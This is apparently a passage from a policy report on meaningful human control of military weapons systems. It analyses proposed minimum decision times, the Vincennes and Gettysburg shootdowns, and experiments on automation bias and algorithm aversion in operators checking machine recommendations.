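On the figures above, the crew could easily follow the rule against one missile at 300 m/s, which leaves 60 seconds, and could still follow it against one at 850 m/s, which leaves 11 seconds. The rule would become impossible to follow only at about 1,100 m/s, a little over three times the speed of sound. If four missiles arrive together at 850 m/s and each needs its own five seconds, the crew need 20 seconds and have 11. If the five-second periods can overlap, the crew can comply with the law, but one officer still has less than three seconds to think about each missile.

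The exemption avoids this problem, since incoming missiles are the clearest case of time-critical defence. It also excludes most engagements at sea in which five seconds would matter. The minimum would apply mainly to engagements with aircraft and boats, in which the crew usually have longer anyway. An attack boat at 40 knots covers about 100 m in five seconds, so a ship that detects it several kilometres away can spend minutes checking.

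A more serious objection is that the exemption depends on the classification that the operator is supposed to check. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a follow-up article by the group's analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, applies the minimum to decisions about people and platforms, such as aircraft and ships, but not to the interception of incoming munitions. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and fired at the F/A-18 because of a false ballistic missile track. Both engagements would probably have been exempt, so the operators would have had no guaranteed time to catch the software's mistaking an aircraft for a missile.

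The proposal also uses the Tornado as evidence that crews have too little time. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the operator less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British inquiry is the better source, because it had witness statements from both countries and data from the aircraft's recorder, and it found that the crew had about a minute to decide. This weakens the argument, because the crew had about twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired. Viteznik accepts that the case does not prove a five-second minimum would have prevented the loss.

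The F/A-18 case supports the idea more strongly. The tactical director did not realise that his order would launch a missile. A compulsory five-second pause with a clear warning of the launch might have let him cancel it. This would have worked only if the exemption did not apply. The warning would also have had to appear on his own screen, because the launchers belonged to batteries elsewhere.

The choice of five seconds is also questionable. The lower limit comes largely from a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars. A driver looks at the road, while an officer in a combat information centre looks at symbols that show software's interpretation of the data, and may have to ask someone else what data they are based on. Viteznik supports the upper limit with research in which ten-second delays in position updates made soldiers worse at identifying friends. That research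 shows the harm of outdated information, not of thinking for longer.

A captain who expects an attack has a strong reason to request a waiver, and commanders could end up granting one to every ship in a war zone. The minimum would then apply mostly in peacetime, when, according to Galluch, Aegis crews already keep their automatic doctrine switched off. Reporting each waiver to Congress would at least leave a record of how often commanders remove the human decision and why.

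The law could do more about weapons that do not need to fire quickly, such as an uncrewed boat hunting for ships. Scharre asked Galluch what he thought of switching Aegis to Auto-Special, enabling its weapons and sending everyone ashore. It was the only question in four hours that Galluch could not answer immediately. Such a system would have no crew to turn the key back after a shot, but a required pause would give someone connected by radio one chance to stop it.

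Another recommendation in *Hands on the Trigger* fits the Patriot cases better. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the maker of an AI system would have to document the system's training data, known failures and the situations in which nobody should use it. Patriot's software was not machine learning, but crews could have learned from a similar document that the system sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles. Deveraux (2026) proposes that the US military train and certify the people who plan for or employ lethal autonomous weapons. The Army has taken some steps in this direction with Patriot. According to Hawley, trainees now study incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened their training.

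## Two shootdowns ordered by people: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

In the Patriot losses, software had mislabelled the target before any operator acted. On two US Navy cruisers, the captain himself decided to fire, and each ship still shot down an aircraft that posed no threat to it. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing about 290 people. USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and both crew members ejected.

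The Vincennes case is much better documented, because the ship's computers recorded on tape which buttons most of the operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared that record with the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the turn of the firing key, but the investigators had only testimony for what the captain, the tactical action officer and the captain's air warfare adviser did at their own display consoles.

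### An airliner takes off into a gun battle

At 06:43 UTC, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Airbus's airway passed over the battle, and the control tower did not warn the pilot.

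Captain William Rogers had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during a battle in April. Standing orders also required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner therefore received that label almost as soon as it crossed the coast, before anyone had weighed the evidence.

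Judged by traffic alone, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner. Airlines had scheduled ten departures that day, while the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. The battle made a military flight more likely than usual, so these figures could not establish which kind of aircraft it was, but nobody seems to have considered them. The crews had learned from experience to expect a military aircraft when they issued a radio challenge. Of 150 challenges that US ships in the Gulf issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

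### How the airliner became an F-14

Transponders answer an IFF query in several modes. Mode II is military, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit it. The ship's main computer matched each reply with the position of a track, and it never held any other code for Flight 655's track.

The identification supervisor also had a separate IFF display, where he could set a range gate to show only replies from a chosen distance. He selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and set the gate there, but the gate did not move with the aircraft. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew several miles towards the ship and the display kept showing replies from around the airport. The weather that day carried radio signals much farther than normal along the surface, so even a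 military aircraft parked on the airfield could have replied.

The supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. The supervisor, not the software, had attached this reply to the airliner's track.

The error soon looked better supported than it was. Several sailors believed that the ship's signals intelligence team had also reported an F-14, but the team denied doing so. Another sailor attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screens that the captain and his adviser used. The supervisor checked the airline timetable and found no match. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

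At about 06:51 an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, because he had noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, and the investigators recorded no attempt to find out what the officer had seen. Other sailors soon told Rogers, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending.

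### From permission to launch

With the aircraft 28 nautical miles away, Rogers's adviser told the task force commander that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the supposed F-14 turned back. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. His flagship had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification and relied on the ship's mistaken one.

Rogers did not fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from an F-14. The crew received permission to point an illuminator at the aircraft. An illuminator is the radar whose reflection off the target guides the missile in its last seconds. Locking a fire-control radar onto an aircraft was also one of the warnings in the ship's orders. The table shows what happened next at the controls.

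| Time (Zulu) | Who acted | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:52–06:53 | Missile system supervisor | Pressed "REQUEST RADIATION ASSIGN" more than 20 times | No illuminator, because authorisation was incomplete |
| 06:52–06:54 | Air warfare coordinator | Pressed "ASSIGN" twice and "ENGAGE" four times | The console kept displaying "SELECT WEAPON" |
| 06:54:05 | Captain | Turned the firing key | Alerts went to the launcher crew's consoles |
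| 06:54:08 | Air warfare coordinator | Pressed "STANDARD MISSILE" | "ORDER SENT" |
| Seconds later | Missile system supervisor | Pressed "REQUEST RADIATION ASSIGN" again | The system assigned an illuminator |
| Seconds later | Missile system supervisor | Asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud | The coordinator confirmed it |
| 06:54:19 | Missile system supervisor | Pressed "FIRING AUTHORIZE" | Last human step complete |
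| 06:54:22 | – | – | First missile launched, and a second one second later |
| 06:54:43 | – | – | First missile hit the airliner |

The interlocks blocked the engagement only while the order was incomplete. The coordinator had asked the system to engage without choosing a weapon, and "SELECT WEAPON" was the correct response. The message concerned only that missing step, and once he found the right button, the system allowed the shot. He was inexperienced, and held the post because Rogers had moved his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him as adviser.

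His fumbling probably delayed the launch by only a few seconds, because he pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. It may have had more effect on the evidence of a threat. The adviser testified that the aircraft seemed to veer towards Elmer Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate it, which he took as a sign of a threat. According to the tapes, Vincennes did not assign an illuminator until after the key turn, so the pilot cannot have been reacting to that radar. Airliners also do not normally carry equipment to detect one.

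Seventeen seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the launch, during which anyone who doubted the target could still have spoken up. The missile system supervisor, who pressed the last button, did pause, but only to ask whether the order was genuine, which it was. He also remembered the aircraft as descending, so he had no reason of his own to refuse.

### What the system recorded and what the captain heard

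| | Recorded by the combat system | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, from 12,370 feet at 06:54:00 to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, at 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Position | Inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre line | Leaving the airway for an attack position |
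| Type | None, as Aegis could not identify aircraft types | F-14 |

The range and altitude reports to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, the sailor passing track data to the command team, began to report that it was descending. His first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He repeated it in every gap on the voice circuit, and towards the end he was shouting. His console would have shown the altitude rising. So would the console in front of the adviser, who passed the reports on without looking at it and testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

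The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit. The sailor was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to dive. This explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test it. The investigators also considered a simpler mistake. The range was falling as the aircraft approached, and the sailor may have read it as altitude, or others may have heard it as altitude.

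Cox gives a third explanation, which is that a track number was reassigned. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides was tracking it as 4131, and when the ships exchanged data, Vincennes's computer correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its carrier. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet but not of the airliner.

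The investigators concluded that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, because track number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out Cox's explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474. Their timeline partly supports him. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester reported a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman as track 4474. A minute later an operator on Vincennes selected that track for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots. Two sailors later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never went much above 385. Stress might make a sailor imagine a dive, but it is less likely to explain why two sailors remembered speeds so close to the other aircraft's.

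The reused number cannot fully explain the false altitude reports to Rogers. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator had selected it, which was about 06:53:45 at the latest. The false reports were only beginning then, and they continued mile after mile. The confusion over numbers may have first suggested a descent, and the sailor's conviction may then have sustained the idea. A recording is unlikely to settle the question, because the internal circuit that carried these reports is not on the list of circuits the ship taped.

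Some of what the crew remembered happened after the shot. One air controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The investigators found that it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The officers who reviewed the investigation report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had held fire at 20 miles, when he believed that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring his warnings. By ten miles he had heard that it was diving, which supports Crist. But Iran's Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles, and his own defences became less effective inside ten, so he might have fired at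 that distance without any report of a dive.

### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles north-east of Vincennes and had less advanced equipment. Its crew heard the report of an F-14, but they also saw that the aircraft was climbing and had a civilian code. Two sailors identified it as a "Haj" flight, their name for this regular service, although the ship's tactical action officer did not remember hearing them. One witness described growing excitement in the combat centre, with people yelling about a commercial aircraft.

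Sides locked its missile radar on to the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have received a warning and reacted, but this aircraft flew on. The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner. According to the investigation, he judged only that it was no threat, because of its path relative to his ship, the absence of fighter radar, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

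Carlson's decision was easier than Rogers's. The aircraft was not heading for Sides, which was not in the gun battle, so he could wait. Even so, he drew the right conclusion from the same signals. He did not pass it on, because he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave Rogers a better picture than his own. Vincennes had recorded the same climb and code, but Rogers was relying on what people told him. A radio message from Sides would have given Rogers an assessment from people who had not heard the shouting in his combat centre.

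### Prudence, displays and the critics

The investigators found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the time he had. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. They also wrote that if he had relied solely on the combat system's data, he "might not have engaged". These findings can both be right, because the data was better than the advice, but a captain normally has to rely on his team. Crowe argued that no team can double-check every report in the heat of battle.

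Rogers was also fighting the gunboats during the three minutes and 40 seconds, which would otherwise have been plenty of time to compare two altitude readings. At 06:50 a shell jammed in his forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat centre.

The displays made checking harder than necessary. The large screens could not show altitude. The smaller console readouts showed it as a number, so a sailor had to remember the previous number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. In the last 43 seconds before impact, the reading rose by about 260 feet every ten seconds. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and find a way to separate vital data from the rest. The investigators also wanted the large screens to show altitude, and they wanted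 an IFF gate that would follow the selected track.

These changes would have addressed both false reports but would not have removed the "F-14" tag, which a sailor had typed on to the same screens. Crowe therefore also wanted the adviser or the coordinator to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. The investigators recommended training with targets that fly like airliners, and Crist set out to correct the rule that labelled everything from Iran an assumed enemy.

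The unanswered radio warnings were weak evidence as well. The investigators counted five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox counts seven and three. None went out on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. The investigators thought he was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency during the climb. They also criticised the standard wording of the warnings for not making clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Yet Rogers and his superiors all treated the silence as a sign of danger.

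According to Cox, some critics in the Navy, including captains of other ships nearby, believed that Rogers had created his own predicament through his earlier decisions. He had taken Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station, received an order to go back, and turned towards the gunboats again when his helicopter reported gunfire. Cox thinks the gunfire was probably a warning. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the pursuit, but the admiral who gave permission to fire on the boats did not know this. Film from a camera team on board shows the crew cheering and shouting.

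The U.S. Department of Defense also recorded the entry into Iranian waters, but left it out of the first version it made public. The investigators found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly. They thought the gun battle excused his divided attention, whereas the critics considered it his first mistake. The finding that he acted prudently is reasonably convincing for the last few minutes but much less so for the whole morning, because his earlier choices helped to leave him so little time. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. No one was disciplined on Fogarty's recommendation, and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

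### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders switched some of the returning jets to air defence. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

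A friendly jet could identify itself to the cruiser mainly through its identification friend or foe (IFF) system or through Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both were unreliable. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone reports that the IFF system sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies with shared tracks. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working.

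Other sources of information were also poor. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Sailors on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone labelled two approaching F/A-18s "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. If a crew believes a broken IFF system is working, they will treat the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

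Hodges decided to engage. Between 23:25 and 23:26 Zulu, Gettysburg fired one missile at each jet. The first crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

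### Who could have stopped it

The strike group's legal officer gave the first warning on the carrier after noticing friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that the strike group's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire.

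Investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That would have been difficult because the second missile followed the first by about a minute. In that time, someone on the carrier would have had to recognise the mistake, give the order and reach the right person on the cruiser. A five-minute delay made success impossible, and would also have left any further jets at risk.

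There were better chances to prevent the incident before the first launch. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to do so, but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for a subordinate's duty to challenge a mistaken decision and persist until someone responds. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy also blamed a lack of cohesion and too little joint training. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Sailors who seldom work with another ship are less likely to know when its aircraft are due back, or whom to call when something looks wrong.

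The investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had accumulated from faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

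The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, so little is public about what the investigators recommended. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of units so they could change their practices. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected other ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Another officer took command of Gettysburg about a month after the shootdown. The Navy says it held people accountable but has not said how.

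### The control worked and the identification failed

On Vincennes the firing controls worked as designed. The tapes show that the system blocked an incomplete order and launched only after the captain had turned the key and the supervisor had authorised firing. The evidence for Gettysburg is less direct, because journalists who read the redacted report did not say which control the crew used or who operated it. But the investigators attributed the launch to the captain's decision, and the accounts mention no accidental firing. An additional key or button on either ship would probably have changed little, since whoever operated it would have believed that the target was hostile.

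Identification failed on both ships, for nearly opposite reasons. The Vincennes crew acted on spoken reports that contradicted the correct code and altitude in the ship's computer. The Gettysburg crew trusted equipment that failed to identify friendly aircraft reliably. The Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their data, so an instruction to trust the system might have saved the airliner. It would not have saved the F/A-18, though an instruction to distrust the system might have. Experiments are needed to measure how often operators make each mistake.

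The supervisor on Vincennes did not realise that his IFF gate was still near the airport, and the watch on Gettysburg did not know that its IFF system was faulty. A display that showed where an IFF reply came from, or warned that the system had stopped working, would have given each crew a reason to doubt the aircraft's label before it fired.

The verdicts differ partly because the investigators used different standards. The Vincennes investigators judged Rogers in 1988 by the information he had used. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision to fire by the "totality of information available" to the captain, including the known faults in his equipment. Rogers's decision would be much harder to defend by that standard, because the airliner's true altitude was on the console in front of his adviser.

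## How well operators check a machine's recommendation

The crew of USS Vincennes overlooked correct data in their computer, and the crew of USS Gettysburg relied on equipment that was not working. Psychologists have studied both kinds of mistake by giving people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong.

An operator can follow bad advice (an error of commission), miss something because the machine did not report it (an error of omission), or reject correct advice. Automation bias covers the first two errors, and algorithm aversion is a tendency towards the third. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Assessing an operator's reliance therefore requires both the rate of following bad advice and the rate of rejecting good advice, because an operator who approves everything never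 makes the second error and one who refuses everything never makes the first.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Checking the aid took only a glance at another part of the screen.

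The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, Skitka reports in *Automation*, an account of the research for NASA. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the omission error rate as 41 per cent with the aid and 3 per cent without it, and the commission error rate as 65 per cent.

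Even so, the aid improved the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so the total alone would not have revealed the new errors. The students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet many still followed the wrong ones. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

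Professional pilots did no better in a related trial that Aviation Today describes. They flew a simulated trip with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400 and received a false message reporting an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Operators' accounts of how they use a machine are therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

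Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch the errors. 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. The co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic to do, which may have been a distraction, but sailors on watch have other work too. The result is discouraging for any arrangement that relies on two people with the same software to check each other.

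### Choosing missiles under time pressure

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. While its control system was still being designed, Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the software should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. They gave 64 students a printed table of the missiles that could reach it. Each student chose a missile once using the table alone and once with circles showing the computer's rating of each missile. For half the students, the instructions included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top-rated missile the wrong choice.

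The circles made decisions faster without significantly changing overall accuracy, but students made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. The designers decided that the software would find every missile that could do the job and leave the ranking to the operator. This was sensible because finding the candidates means applying fixed rules about fuel and warheads, while the best choice may depend on information the computer doesn't have.

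A ranked list can direct attention even when the ranking is meaningless. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the possible matches from a fingerprint database before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. A ranked list of threats may affect an officer in the same way.

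Cummings also studied time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, most of them students, match missiles to missions in five minutes. In the harder version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. This doubled the odds that participants would use the software, but their scores did not fall significantly. The participant with the best score under pressure accepted the computer's plan and then reassigned two missiles.

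Relying more on software under pressure can therefore be reasonable. In this experiment, the software's plans were usually not the best possible, but they never broke a firm rule, so using them was a sensible way to save time. Accepting a wrong identity label is different, because nothing guarantees a minimally safe result.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot gave people random advice. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and chose whether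 to launch a missile.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Kept the identification when the robot agreed | 99% | 98% |
| Correct before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. Participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since those who first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their answer than those who first answered "enemy".

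Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, though changing an answer is reasonable if the adviser is more accurate than you. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They would have had trouble discovering that it answered at random, because nobody told them which answers were right. Suppose a participant is correct 72 per cent of the time and an independent adviser 90 per cent. They would agree on about eight trials in 12. The random robot agreed on about six, but the good adviser would also have a one-in-six chance of agreeing on six or fewer. The participants' mistake was to assume at the start that the robot was competent. A sailor with new software could make the same assumption, especially if nobody tells them whether its labels were correct.

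Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

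People with the least background in AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which slight knowledge makes people trust AI too much. The pattern is plausible, but some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants had also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

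### Do newer studies agree?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

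Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. That is encouraging, because evidence of testing is a good reason to trust a machine. Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this because the cadets also volunteered, chose a military career, and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

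Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion is the more common problem. The true rate of wrongful rejection is probably much lower, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which would give about 520 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

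Other sources give better support for aversion. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of military decisions that found strong evidence of it, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice across many kinds of task. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But these written comments may not match how participants would act, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had also described themselves as careful.

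Experienced professionals still follow bad advice, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

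The results for current AI models are similar. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model had passed to humans because it was not confident of its answers, 76 of which were wrong. People who saw the model's outputs did much better than people without help on the questions it had right. On the questions it had wrong, where human judgement was most necessary, they did no worse but not significantly better, and they adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

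The newer work confirms that people follow wrong advice even when they could check it. The rate varies widely, from about 8 per cent of wrong recommendations among the cadets to 67 per cent in Holbrook's online experiment. People seem more likely to follow a machine when they are unsure of their own answer. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The largest gap in this research concerns serving officers. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it covered what makes them trust AI rather than whether they catch its mistakes.

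### What a check is worth

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 20 are wrong. The operator has time to check 30 per cent of them, chosen at random, and approves the rest without checking them. On average, the operator checks 6 wrong recommendations and 294 sound ones. If the operator catches 70 per cent of the errors checked, about 4 wrong shots are stopped and about 16 go ahead. If the operator also rejects 5 per cent of the sound recommendations checked, the ship doesn't fire about 15 shots that it should have.

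| | Checks 30% at random | Checks everything | Checks the 30% that the software marks as least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots stopped | 4.2 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Wrong shots that go through | 15.8 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Sound shots lost | 14.7 | 49 | 14.3 |
| Sound shots lost for each wrong one stopped | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column assumes that 15 of the 20 errors are among the recommendations with the lowest confidence.

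Whether the check does more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. With random checking, the operator loses 3.5 sound shots for each wrong one stopped, so the check is worthwhile only if a wrong shot is at least 3.5 times as bad as a lost one. Checking everything stops more wrong shots but doesn't change this ratio. If every lost shot meant a missile hit the ship and killed as many people as a wrong shot would, the crew would do better to approve everything. But a ship usually has another chance to stop an attacker. If later defences stop nine in ten of the attackers that the operator wrongly spares, the 15 lost shots result in about 1.5 hits, which do much less harm than the 4 wrongful shots prevented would have done.

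The balance also changes with the share of recommendations that are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 were wrong instead of 20, the operator would lose only about 0.6 sound shots for each wrong one stopped. An approval step that is useful in crowded peacetime waters can therefore do harm in a missile attack, even if the operator is equally skilled in both.

Only 4 of the roughly 19 recommendations the operator rejected were wrong, so nearly four in five rejections were mistakes. A captain reviewing them could easily conclude that the operator is too suspicious and should trust the system more. But an operator who trusted it more would also stop fewer wrong shots.

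The example's catch rate of 70 per cent is optimistic compared with the founding experiment, in which students resisted only 35 per cent of the wrong instructions. The example also leaves out errors of omission, in which the software fails to recommend firing at a real missile and the operator has no recommendation to check.

### What helps and what does not

Displaying uncertainty can make checks more efficient, as the last column of the table shows, because the operator can spend time on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. This works only if the software's confidence predicts its errors well and the operator judges the doubtful cases independently. People often failed to judge independently in the test with 122 questions.

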